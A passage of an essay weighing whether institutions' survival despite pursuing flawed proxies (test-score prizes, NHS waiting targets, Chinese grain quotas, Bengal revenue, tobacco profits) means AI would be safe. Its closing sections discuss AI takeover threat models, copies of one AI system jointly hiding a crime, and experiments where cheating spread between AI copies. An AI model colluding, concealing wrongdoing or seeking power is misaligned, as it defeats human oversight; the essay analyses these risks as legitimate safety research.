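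By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the others, but nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from more pupils taking the exams. Averaged across subjects, a pupil who missed the exams was counted as scoring about 13, while those who took them averaged 38. Getting an average pupil to turn up therefore raised that pupil's counted score by about 25 points, even if the pupil had learned nothing extra. Turnout rose by seven percentage points, which added about 1.8 points to a school's average. Pupils who took the exams also scored about 1.7 points higher, but only 59% took them, so this added 1.0 point.

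Some of the rest may have been exam technique. The charity gave pupils a separate exam that had no bearing on the prizes. In the second year, most questions on that exam were no longer multiple choice, and the scheme's estimated effect on it was close to zero. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had assigned more homework, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at other schools. The schools' advantage on the formula disappeared once the prizes ended.

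Still, Glewwe and colleagues found no sign of harm. Dropout rates did not rise, and scores on the separate exam did not fall. Their estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in learning. Rewarding test scores can produce broader gains. In a similar trial in India that they describe, by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, teacher bonuses raised scores even in subjects that earned no bonus and on questions in an unfamiliar format.

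### A worker with several tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that helps explain why results differ. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a stronger reward for the measured tasks may draw effort away from the rest.

In a simple version, a teacher spends *t* hours a week on material that the test covers and *u* hours on everything else, such as class discussion. The bonus is *b* for each hour's worth of test results, and *C*(*t*, *u*) is what the effort costs the teacher personally. The teacher chooses *t* and *u* to maximize

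*bt* − *C*(*t*, *u*).

The teacher's best choice is to prepare for the test until the burden of one more hour equals *b*, and to do other work until one more hour would start to be a burden. Time on other work, *u*, can be above zero, because most teachers enjoy some of their work and would do it without a bonus. But if preparing for the test leaves them more tired, other work becomes a burden sooner, so raising *b* increases *t* and reduces *u*.

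Suppose a teacher with no bonus spends six hours on test preparation and six on untested work. Each increase in the bonus adds two hours of test preparation, one taken from the untested work and one from the teacher's free time. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so the value to them is *t* × *u*, where *t* is the hours of test preparation and *u* is the hours of untested work.

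| Bonus | Tested work, *t* | Untested work, *u* | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 step | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 steps | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 steps | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 steps | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| 6 steps | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Test results improve at every step. Pupils gain from a small bonus, but after three steps they are back where they started, and after six the value to them is zero. If both hours came out of the untested work, even the first step would reduce the value to 32, and it would be best to pay no bonus.

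Other assumptions give better results. If the value to pupils were *t* + *u*, it would rise with every step in the table. Glewwe and colleagues note that effort on unmeasured tasks can also increase if the two kinds of work complement each other. In Kenya, teachers gave preparation sessions in the evenings, on weekends and during vacations, so the extra hours may have come largely from their free time, which could explain why nothing else got measurably worse.

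### Keeping the pressure low

An employer who knows that a measure leaves out a lot may therefore do best to attach only a small reward to it, or to pay a flat salary. Many institutions do something like this. Chicago's schools tested children for years before they attached penalties to the results. In Kenya, teachers' pay and promotion depended mostly on their education and experience, and they were difficult to dismiss.

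If a school system does tolerably well partly because it deliberately avoids pushing too hard to raise test scores, its success supports the survival argument only as evidence that weak optimization of a bad proxy is tolerable. It is little evidence about strong optimization. Grace makes a similar point about systems that pursue their goals only halfheartedly, though here the halfheartedness can be good management. AI developers can also hold back, for example by ending training early, but they have to choose to do so.

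Low pressure also causes problems. Observers in Kenya found that teachers were missing from 27% of their classes, and that other teachers were drinking tea in the staff room during lessons. Paying a flat salary protects untested work only if teachers want to do that work.

People facing a target may also hold back for their own reasons. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this in Soviet state enterprises. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a director who far exceeded the target would face a much harder one the next year. A sensible director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. This limited how hard firms pursued their output figures, but quality, which the figures left out, was still widely neglected throughout the Soviet period.

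### Waiting times in England

In 2000, patients in England's National Health Service often waited many months for non-emergency hospital treatment. That year the government introduced a policy that critics called "targets and terror". The government set a maximum wait of 18 months, planned to cut it in stages to six by the end of 2005, and published each hospital's results. Managers who did badly could lose their jobs, and those who did well gained more freedom to run their hospitals.

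Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt this regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares the two countries using data from 1997 to 2004. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. More than half of the difference came from waits growing longer in Scotland. Waits also grew longer in Wales and Northern Ireland, so they would probably have done so in England without the targets.

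Propper and colleagues found little sign that English hospitals neglected other care to meet the target for non-emergency waits. The hospitals treated 11% more non-emergency patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict, and they did not admit fewer emergency patients or send people home earlier. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among heart attack patients. A target for non-emergency waits is unlikely to have saved people having heart attacks, so other changes in England probably affected these results too. But when English hospitals were compared with one another, death rates were no higher where the pressure from the target was greater.

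Hospitals did some manipulation of the waiting list. They could suspend or remove patients, and neither group counted toward the target. When the share of a hospital's patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter and suspended or removed about 22 more. Propper and colleagues suggest that the suspensions and removals may have been better management of the lists, or too few to affect overall results. They acknowledge that their measures cover only treated patients, and that some of those removed may never have received hospital treatment.

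Bevan and Hood looked at a wider set of health targets and found more problems. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before this became a key target, some reached only 40% in that time, and by early 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%. However, an official study found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their records to bring response times under eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some made people wait in ambulances outside until staff were sure of meeting the limit. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Two years earlier the survey figure was 69%, so service probably improved, though by less than the official figures implied.

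The worst case involved a hospital's target for new eye appointments. As the multitask model predicts, the hospital met the target by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Propper and colleagues checked the quality of care using death rates, which would not have revealed this harm.

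In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. Because nobody audited the figures systematically, evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly, and Bevan and Hood conclude that no one knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Propper and colleagues' comparison with Scotland partly resolves this uncertainty for hospital waits. Their finding that the targets helped patients on average is compatible with the evidence that some hospitals harmed people to meet them.

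Ministers kept tightening the limit on waiting times, which reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. But by the mid-2020s the number of people waiting in England had tripled in a decade, to 7.4 million, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity. Scotland's list also tripled between 2013 and 2024, so the targets are unlikely to be the main reason.

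### Cameras in Indian classrooms

The prizes in Kenya did not reduce teacher absence, but a trial in rural India paid teachers for attendance. Duflo and Hanna (2005), in *Monitoring Works*, randomly chose 60 of 120 informal single-teacher schools for the scheme. Each teacher there received a tamper-resistant camera that recorded the date and time. A child photographed the teacher and the other pupils at the start and end of each school day, and the teacher's pay depended on the photographs.

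During unannounced visits, 22% of teachers were absent in the schools with cameras, compared with 42% in the others. When schools were open, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be teaching, so those with cameras were not just turning up for the photographs. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras, and their pupils were 40% more likely to be admitted to regular schools. *Incentives Work*, a later paper by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), puts the fall in absence at 21 percentage points and finds that teachers responded strongly to the money.

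Attendance is a much cruder proxy for education than an exam. A teacher could satisfy it by sitting in the classroom all day and teaching nothing. Rewarding it worked anyway, probably because teachers who came to school more often gave up time elsewhere, not time spent on some other part of the children's education. Attendance was also hard to fake, and pupils needed their teachers to be there. Once in the classroom, these teachers taught about as much as their colleagues did. A proxy can therefore leave out nearly everything of value and still do good under strong pressure, if the people pursuing it supply the rest of their own accord.

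Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about features a measure leaves out does not apply here, because teaching does not lower the attendance of a teacher who is already in the room. But an agent with no interest in teaching would still have no reason to teach.

### How far a proxy drifts

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rewarding or selecting for an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal. They find this mechanism in neuroscience, economics and ecology, and it can operate without anyone intending it. For example, if peahens choose mates by their tails because good tails usually go with good health, selection favors anything that produces a good tail, including traits unrelated to health.

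John and colleagues call this mechanism "proxy failure", but they use the term more broadly, for any weakening of the link between the proxy and the goal. They stress that the failure is often only partial, which fits the human studies well. Chicago's test scores became less trustworthy without becoming worthless. England's waiting times fell even though hospitals manipulated the lists, so a proxy can become a worse guide while the thing it stands for continues to improve.

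Partial failure gives the survival argument some support, because it shows that putting pressure on a proxy does not always lead to disaster. But a failure may be partial either because the proxy and the goal are so closely tied that no amount of pressure could separate them, or because the pressure was weak. Most of these studies compare only two levels of pressure, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the multitask example, an observer who compared no bonus with a bonus of one step would see only improvement. The rewards in Kenya were modest, and Chicago did not use its harshest penalty on any elementary school in the years that Jacob and Levitt studied, so we don't know what a much stronger incentive would have done.

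These institutions were also small parts of a society that could notice what they did and correct it. In Chicago, the district gave outside researchers its records and used their retests to discipline teachers and principals. In Kenya, the charity had its own exam. In England, auditors inspected waiting lists, patients answered surveys, and a parliamentary committee learned about the people who had lost their sight. In each case, somebody outside the institution could independently check what the measure was meant to capture, or at least a better proxy for it, and somebody had the authority to act.

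Studies like these cannot show what happens when an institution pursuing a proxy also controls the evidence, or is stronger than those who would correct it, as some governments were when their national targets led to mass deaths. The studies are also biased toward gaps that can be detected, because researchers can document a gap between a measure and true value only if someone has another way to observe true value.

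### When people come to value the measure

Correction also depends on people still wanting what the measure was supposed to represent. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for when a simplified measure replaces a person's richer values. Someone might start counting steps to become healthier and end up pacing the bedroom at midnight with a sore knee to reach 10,000. This person isn't cheating, but has come to treat the number as the goal.

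Neth agrees with Nguyen that measures distort people's values, but adds that they also help people make decisions when their actual values are too complicated to measure. Someone who would otherwise not exercise may be better off following a step count, even if they get a sore knee. Whether value capture does harm on balance depends on what the measure omits and how hard people pursue it.

Value capture differs from gaming. Bevan and Hood cite the argument that targets can turn "knights", who serve the public, into "knaves", who serve themselves, by rewarding whoever produces the right numbers. A knave who falsifies ambulance times still knows what counts as a fast response, and could tell an inquiry that the records are false. A manager whose values have been captured by the target may sincerely believe that a hospital with good figures is a good hospital, and so would not know there was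 a problem to report.

This would make the multitask problem worse. In the example, the teacher spends six hours on untested work without any bonus, only because it seems worth doing. If years of test scores changed the teacher's mind, the teacher would stop doing that work, and abolishing the bonus would not bring it back. Parents who had come to judge schools by the same scores would be unlikely to complain.

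The Kenyan trial gives a little evidence against such a lasting change. In the year after the prizes ended, exam turnout was no higher in the schools that had been eligible for them than in the others, so teachers apparently stopped pursuing the measure once the prizes stopped. But the scheme lasted only two years, and the prizes were tea sets and bed linen. Teachers whose whole careers had depended on exam results might have kept pursuing the measure for longer.

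## Disasters caused by states and companies pursuing narrow aims

In 1958, officials in China competed to report the largest grain harvests. Their careers could depend on the result, whereas the teachers in Kenya's prize scheme were competing for suits and tea sets. The famine that followed in China killed more people than any other in history. Anyone who claims that institutions have pursued imperfect goals "without catastrophe" has to account for that famine and for the deaths companies have caused in pursuit of revenue and profit. It also matters whether the damage came from the narrow aim or from ignorance, ideology or malice.

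### Grain targets in China

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize China rapidly. By the time it began, the state controlled nearly all the country's food. It had banned private grain markets, and peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. After each autumn harvest, the government collected a quota of grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Reported harvests and grain deliveries served as proxies for the prosperity the campaign promised.

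Local officials soon learned what Mao wanted to hear. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan province reported a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tons per hectare, and by September a claim from Qinghai had reached 64 tons. The record claim for rice was about 450 tons per hectare, more than 60 times what Chinese rice fields average today. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, list 22 provinces that reported their 1958 output to the central government. All of them exaggerated, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

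China's leaders knew the figures were inflated and tried to correct for it. The vice premier in charge of agriculture made what he considered a cautious estimate of 425 million tons for the 1958 harvest, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons. Expecting a surplus, the government reduced the area sown with grain by about 10% in 1959. That year it also exported a net 4.16 million tons of grain, enough to feed about 22 million people for a year.

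Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that China's grain quotas turned a poor harvest into a famine. The government set each region's quota in advance, using production figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from regions that grew more. In a simplified example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain to survive. The government sets quotas that should leave all three with about 134 tons on average, and does not change them after the harvest.

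| Tons of grain | Productive region | Less productive region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tons of grain and needs only 300. The countryside as a whole keeps just enough. But the productive region starves, because it loses the most grain when harvests fall and still has to deliver the same quota.

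The famine followed this pattern. Meng and colleagues calculate that in 1959 the countryside kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the amount needed to prevent mass deaths. Yet death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in ordinary years. The researchers estimate that the inflexible quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths.

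Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. After floods in 1954, for example, the government reduced Hubei's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent grain there. They argue that the government stopped adjusting quotas to harvests in 1959 because leaders in Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were. Provincial officials were already returning more grain to the worst-hit rural areas that year, but the central government did not direct grain toward the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The two explanations are compatible, since false reports would make an outdated quota even more excessive.

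### Careers, objections and the end of the famine

Ambition may also have led officials to take too much grain. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It found that alternates took about 3% more grain, which was associated with about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people. However, the editors of the American Political Science Review (2023), which had published the article, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) instead compared officials just above and just below the line between the two ranks, and found a larger gap. It remains plausible that ambition made the famine worse, but the 2011 estimates of its effect are not safe to rely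 on.

Few people could object. The press printed only successes, and there were no grain prices to reveal a shortage. At a leadership meeting at Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign and the false harvest reports. Mao purged him, and the party then punished more than 3 million members. Meng and colleagues believe that if Mao had heeded Peng, the state could have taken less grain that autumn and saved lives. Fan and colleagues note that Peng's letter to Mao did not mention famine, but they agree that his fate frightened other officials into silence.

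The harm had several causes besides the targets. Ideology drove the rush to industrialize, which took millions of workers out of the fields. Ignorance also contributed. A campaign to exterminate sparrows removed birds that had been controlling crop pests, and research described in VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) found that this reduced harvests and added to the deaths. China was also one of the poorest countries in the world, as *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) emphasizes, so it had little margin for error.

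Some writers accuse Mao of knowingly letting millions starve. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, since peasants were the party's main supporters. But the leaders were ignorant partly because they had punished people who told them the truth.

The famine is an imperfect example of proxy failure, because a well-informed government that cared only about grain would have kept its peasants fed to maintain production. In 1960 the harvest fell again, partly because farmworkers were weak and people had eaten the seed. Reported output had stopped measuring real output, as Goodhart's law predicts. By acting on the reports, the government harmed both its people and the grain output it was using as a proxy.

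The government that caused the famine also ended it. In October 1960 Mao learned about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and imported 5.8 million tons, up from 66,000 the year before. It also reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. The procurement system otherwise changed little, but China had no more famines.

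Estimates of famine deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 million to 32.5 million. The estimates depend heavily on how many people would have died anyway. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated famine toll by about 2 million over three years. Ó Gráda objects that the historian Frank Dikötter reached 45 million by assuming an implausibly low normal rate of ten per thousand. A reviewer of *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books notes that 45 million is 10 million above most experts' estimates but calls it "not preposterous".

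Births that never happened also complicate the count of famine deaths. According to the Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old*, China had about 52 million fewer people in 1962 than earlier growth would have predicted. Deaths account for about 36 million of that shortfall. Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959–1961)*, argues that the population statistics are misleading. Few if any mainstream historians accept revisionist claims about the famine, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities*.

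### Land revenue in Bengal

In 1765 the East India Company, a British trading corporation with its own army, gained the right to collect Bengal's land revenue. Four years later the rains failed. The famine that followed killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

The Company's proxy was revenue, which paid for its soldiers, its trade and its shareholders' dividends. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor of Bengal, reported to its directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died in the famine. Yet the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine began. Hastings explained that its collectors had kept the revenue up by force. W. W. Hunter, a British official who later studied the local records, found that the Company had canceled less than 5% of the land tax in the worst year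 and raised it by 10% for the next.

If these accounts are right, Bengal is a clearer case of proxy failure than China. The Company's measure of success recovered and then passed its earlier level while people were still suffering from the famine, which lasted until 1773. The collectors could see the villages they were taxing, so they did harm without being misled by false reports.

It is less clear how much of the death toll to blame on revenue collection. Drought and bad harvests started the famine, and the Environment & Society Portal lists both these and British economic and administrative policies as causes. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* reports that people in India and Bangladesh see the famine as a product of the Company's greed, but also describes the famine as poorly documented. Until 1772 the Company left most of the administration to officials of the nawab, the local ruler,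 so its defenders can argue that it did not yet govern Bengal. However, an institution that takes a country's revenue without having to govern it has even less reason to care about the people than one that does govern.

The death toll is uncertain too. Hastings had no census, and the usual figure of ten million depends on estimates like his. The historian Rajat Datta has proposed a much lower total of about 1.2 million. In *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, Borah keeps to about ten million and calls the famine the deadliest in Indian history. The famine was a disaster even on the lowest estimate, but the estimates differ eightfold, so it is impossible to say how many people the Company's demands killed.

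Bengal's peasants had no say in how the Company was run, and news took about six months to reach London. Reports of the famine caused an outcry in Europe, but Parliament placed the Company under closer supervision only in 1773, after the Company had run short of money and asked the government for a loan. Borah argues that the famine helped cause the financial crisis of 1772. If so, the Company's methods eventually damaged its own finances, which gave outsiders the power to intervene.

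### Tobacco and leaded petrol

Tobacco companies, which lack a state's power to coerce, pursue profit by selling a legal product to people who want it. That product kills more than 7 million people a year, including more than 1.6 million nonsmokers who breathe other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). At that rate, tobacco kills more people in three years than China's famine did by the lowest estimates.

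Smoking deaths differ from the starvation in China in that many smokers enjoy smoking, and most of the people it kills are older than the children who starved. But cigarette sales are a poor measure of what smokers want, because nicotine is addictive. In the countries WHO surveyed, an average of more than 60% of smokers said they intended to quit.

The tobacco companies could not plead ignorance for long. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the leading American manufacturers bought newspaper advertisements that cast doubt on the evidence and promised to put their customers' health first. In 1963 the top lawyer at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 its chief executive told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. In 2006 US federal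 judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Doctors and journalists could object openly throughout this period, and governments eventually acted. An international treaty has committed its members since 2005 to measures such as advertising bans and health warnings, and now covers more than 90% of the world's people. The share of adults who use tobacco fell from 26.2% in 2010 to 19.5% in 2024, according to UN News (2025). The Pan American Health Organization's *WHO tobacco trends report* puts the fall at 120 million users.

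The correction is far from complete. Only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's people, tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends, and more than 100 million people now use e-cigarettes. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco's Toll On Global Health* (2026) estimates that tobacco killed more than 100 million people in the 20th century and will kill a billion in the 21st if current trends continue. That would take an average of 10 million deaths a year, well above the present rate, which would still lead to about 700 million deaths over the century.

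Leaded petrol took even longer to end. In the 1920s General Motors and its partners began selling tetraethyl lead, an additive that made car engines run more smoothly. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 workers at a New Jersey plant died after exposure to the additive. Public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through cities. An official committee found no grounds for a ban but called for more research, and the industry funded most of it for the next four decades. Independent research in the 1960s showed that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

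The harm here came partly from the companies' aim and partly from real uncertainty, since nobody in 1925 could measure what small doses did to children's brains. But the companies had a reason to leave that uncertainty unresolved, and they controlled most of the money for research on it.

### Concentrated power and blocked correction

| Case | Proxy | Source of power | From early warning to main correction | Deaths |
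|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Reported harvests and grain deliveries | A state that controlled all food | About 2 years | 16.5–45 million |
| Bengal | Land revenue | An army and the right to tax | About 4 years | About 1–10 million |
| Tobacco | Profit | Addiction, advertising and lobbying | 55 years, and still incomplete | More than 7 million a year |
| Leaded petrol | Profit | Control of the product and much of the research | Nearly a century | No agreed total |

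People died fastest where power was most concentrated and objecting was most dangerous. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese peasants could not keep their grain or leave, and a minister who complained lost his job. Smokers, by contrast, can quit, though with difficulty, and their doctors can advise them to.

The total harm fits this pattern less well. Tobacco has killed more people than the Great Leap Forward did, mostly in countries where critics were free to speak. Concentrated power also did not always delay correction. Once Mao accepted that there was a famine, his government reversed its policies within months, whereas open societies have been arguing with tobacco companies since the 1950s. This may be partly because a famine becomes very difficult to deny after two years, while smoking may take decades to kill someone, and no single death proves that smoking was the cause.

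These four cases cannot establish a general rule, because they were chosen for having gone badly. They leave out governments with concentrated power that pursued crude targets without killing large numbers of people. One example is China itself after 1961, when the same party still controlled the press and the grain but took a smaller share of the harvest, and there was no famine. This suggests that how hard a government pursues its target matters, as well as whether anyone can object.

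Broader figures add only a little to the evidence from the Chinese famine. Meng and colleagues report that more than 60% of the 20th century's famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s, but the Chinese famine accounts for most of those deaths. These countries were also poor, and poor countries without central planning have had terrible famines too. More than 2 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943–44, under a British government preoccupied with the war.

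### Whether there has been no catastrophe

Misaligned institutions have caused recoverable disasters, including China's famine, tobacco, slavery and factory farming, but so far no irrecoverable catastrophe. The claim that they have operated "without catastrophe" is therefore true only if it refers to irrecoverable catastrophe, and premise 3 of the survival argument is limited to that meaning.

These disasters still show how weak the argument's conclusion is. By its definition, an AI system that killed 30 million people would count as tolerable if everyone else could rebuild afterward. People who cite civilization's survival as a reason to relax about AI usually have a much more reassuring claim in mind.

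The death tolls could also give a false impression of how close civilization came to collapse. Even the highest estimate for the Great Leap Forward is about 1.5% of the people then alive, but regional losses could be much greater. If Hastings was right, a third of the people in Bengal died. The Chinese government could take grain only from its own people, about a fifth of humanity, and the East India Company could take revenue only from the regions it controlled. These limits may explain much of why the losses were small on a world scale, and the effects of nuclear weapons and climate change are not confined in the same way.

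Recovery also depended on people and resources that the institution had not destroyed or taken over. Parliament could overrule the East India Company because the Company did not control it. Courts could force tobacco companies to hand over their files. In 1961 China could buy grain from countries that had taken no part in the Great Leap Forward.

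## What has restrained human institutions, and whether it would restrain AI

Rivals, laws and reluctant staff may have helped keep misaligned institutions from causing an irrecoverable catastrophe. The survival argument assumes that the same restraints would work on AI systems. They might not, because developers can copy AI systems, which can act much faster than people and may need little help from them.

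### The replies to Grace

Grace challenged anyone who fears AI more than corporations to name the difference and show that it holds. Soares replied that humans can't combine into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, someone should indeed load the right values into them. He therefore accepts the conclusion that Grace expected readers to reject, and would worry about a company too if its employees could form a single mind far more capable than any person.

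Jenner and Treutlein's answer, that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, depends on a forecast that people will keep asking AI systems for harder things. Some goals, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves, and others become harder through competition. If one party in an election has an AI system that is extremely good at placing advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it. Eventually, they argue, people will want things that are harder to achieve than overpowering humanity, and will build systems capable of both. They concede that economic competition could end very badly even without AI, but they expect that to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if at all.

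A commenter on their reply objected that the power needed to defeat humanity keeps rising. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat it. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people's weapons have improved too. AI systems that work for people might similarly keep other AI systems in check. One of the reply's authors admitted that it had not addressed this well, but still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it.

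A commenter on Grace's essay raised a different objection to the corporate example, that it is too early to call corporations' record safe. Corporations are building advanced AI faster than anyone else, and if AI destroys humanity, a person who warned 500 years ago against inventing corporations will have been right.

Another critic thought Grace had chosen the wrong institutions, because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations, and the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them. Companies may look safer partly because governments would not let them own such weapons, and might restrain any company that threatened to become a rival. The critic imagined advising people on another Earth, where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family,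 and thought it would be a mistake to tell them only about our companies. The critic was unsure whether the record of governments supports the case for AI risk or undermines it.

A reader replied that states, unlike companies, are supposed to serve their citizens. The worst famine in history still happened under a state, even though that purpose ought to make states safer. A government can also restrain a company by fining it or breaking it up, while only a government's own people and other governments can stop it.

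### Abilities close to a person's own

A company can do far more than any one person, but people can usually understand its plans, because people made them. Grace attributes most human power to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Being cleverer than everyone else lets a person use more of what society already knows, but rarely gives them a technology that nobody else can match.

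Critics of powerful institutions have benefited from being able to evaluate those institutions' arguments. The lead industry had far more money than the independent scientists who challenged it, but it could not produce arguments too difficult for them to check.

Grace uses the same reasoning to doubt that one slightly superhuman AI system could quickly take over the world. Such a system might contribute more to a research project than the best human scientist, but still much less than society as a whole. Grace also thinks AI systems would probably absorb existing knowledge and coordinate better than people, and that the total amount of new thinking matters. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

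Copying makes such numbers much easier to reach. A government that wants a second von Neumann has to hope one is born and then spend decades educating the child. A developer with an equally able AI system can run a second copy as soon as it has the computers. The restraint would therefore weaken even if no single system became much cleverer than a person.

### Disagreement inside an institution

Employees only partly share their employer's aims, and some leak its secrets. Brown & Williamson's 1963 memo calling nicotine addictive became public in 1994 after a paralegal at a law firm working for the company secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents. Coup plotters have a similar problem because they need help from many people, any of whom might report them. People willing to break their oaths also have little reason to trust one another.

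AI systems might disagree with each other less than people do, especially if they were all copies of one model. A company that replaced 10,000 employees with copies of one system would lose the differences between those employees. If one copy was willing to hide a crime, the others might well be too.

AI systems would not necessarily unite against people. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* compared them to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else but have never tried, because they don't think of themselves as a group. An AI system trained to catch deception has no obvious reason to side with a deceiver just because both are AIs. A system planning a takeover would also have to reveal its plans to other systems, any of which might expose it. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the systems are reliably aligned. If they aren't, they might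 fight one another, but people might fare no better than if the systems had united.

Vaid's experiments give some support to both sides, since cheating spread easily between copies but warnings from honest agents limited it. Disagreement may therefore restrain AI systems only to the extent that organizations choose a variety of models, including some that object to wrongdoing.

### Rivals of similar strength

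When one state becomes too strong, others often combine against it, as European powers did against Napoleon. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that people get along partly because nobody has to find out what anyone else would do with unlimited power. Human values differ, and many people might be terrible rulers of the universe, but checks and balances make this less important. Carlsmith writes that AI alignment therefore starts to look more like a problem about the balance of power than one about values.

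Carlsmith does not find this very comforting, since AI might upset the balance. Many competing AI systems would not be enough either. If one wanted to fill the world with staples and another with thumbtacks, they might reach a compromise that left no room for people. Carlsmith concludes that whoever cares about people needs enough power to protect them, though not enough to rule everyone else.

One reader thought this kind of argument might prove too much. Every newborn child is another agent with somewhat different values, and population growth reduces each living person's share of power. Yet a world of 8 billion people is probably better to live in than one of 800 million, even for a purely selfish person. The reader added that AI systems could be different if they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or naturally sided with one another. Unlike AI systems, children also take about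 20 years to grow up, and they depend on the people already here during that time.

Rory Svarc, a critic of the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, made a similar comparison with nation-states, which often have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. The philosophers agreed in general, but replied that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. People might have no way to threaten an AI system vastly more powerful than they are. The Inca Empire, for example, stopped being a rival to Spain once Spanish soldiers arrived. The philosophers also noted that they were considering the risk from AI over thousands of years, and that states might themselves cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time.

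Svarc also argued that a state can want power and still care a little about foreigners. Cappelen and colleagues accept that an AI system might care about people in the same way. But they warn that people may treat AI systems badly, by taking their labor and constantly destroying and replacing them, which would give the systems a stronger reason to seek power.

One argument compares a single superintelligent AI system with many. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, about half will be aligned. If they all bargain peacefully, the aligned systems will end up with about half the world's resources, and humanity will survive. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to an even chance of all or nothing.

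The advantage could disappear if the systems fought instead of bargaining, if even a few misaligned ones could easily kill everyone, or if making a system safe also made it weaker. Cappelen and colleagues find it hard to say which situation would be better for humanity. Rivalry has restrained states only while each could defend itself, whereas people would rely on AI systems to defend them.

### Law in place of shared values

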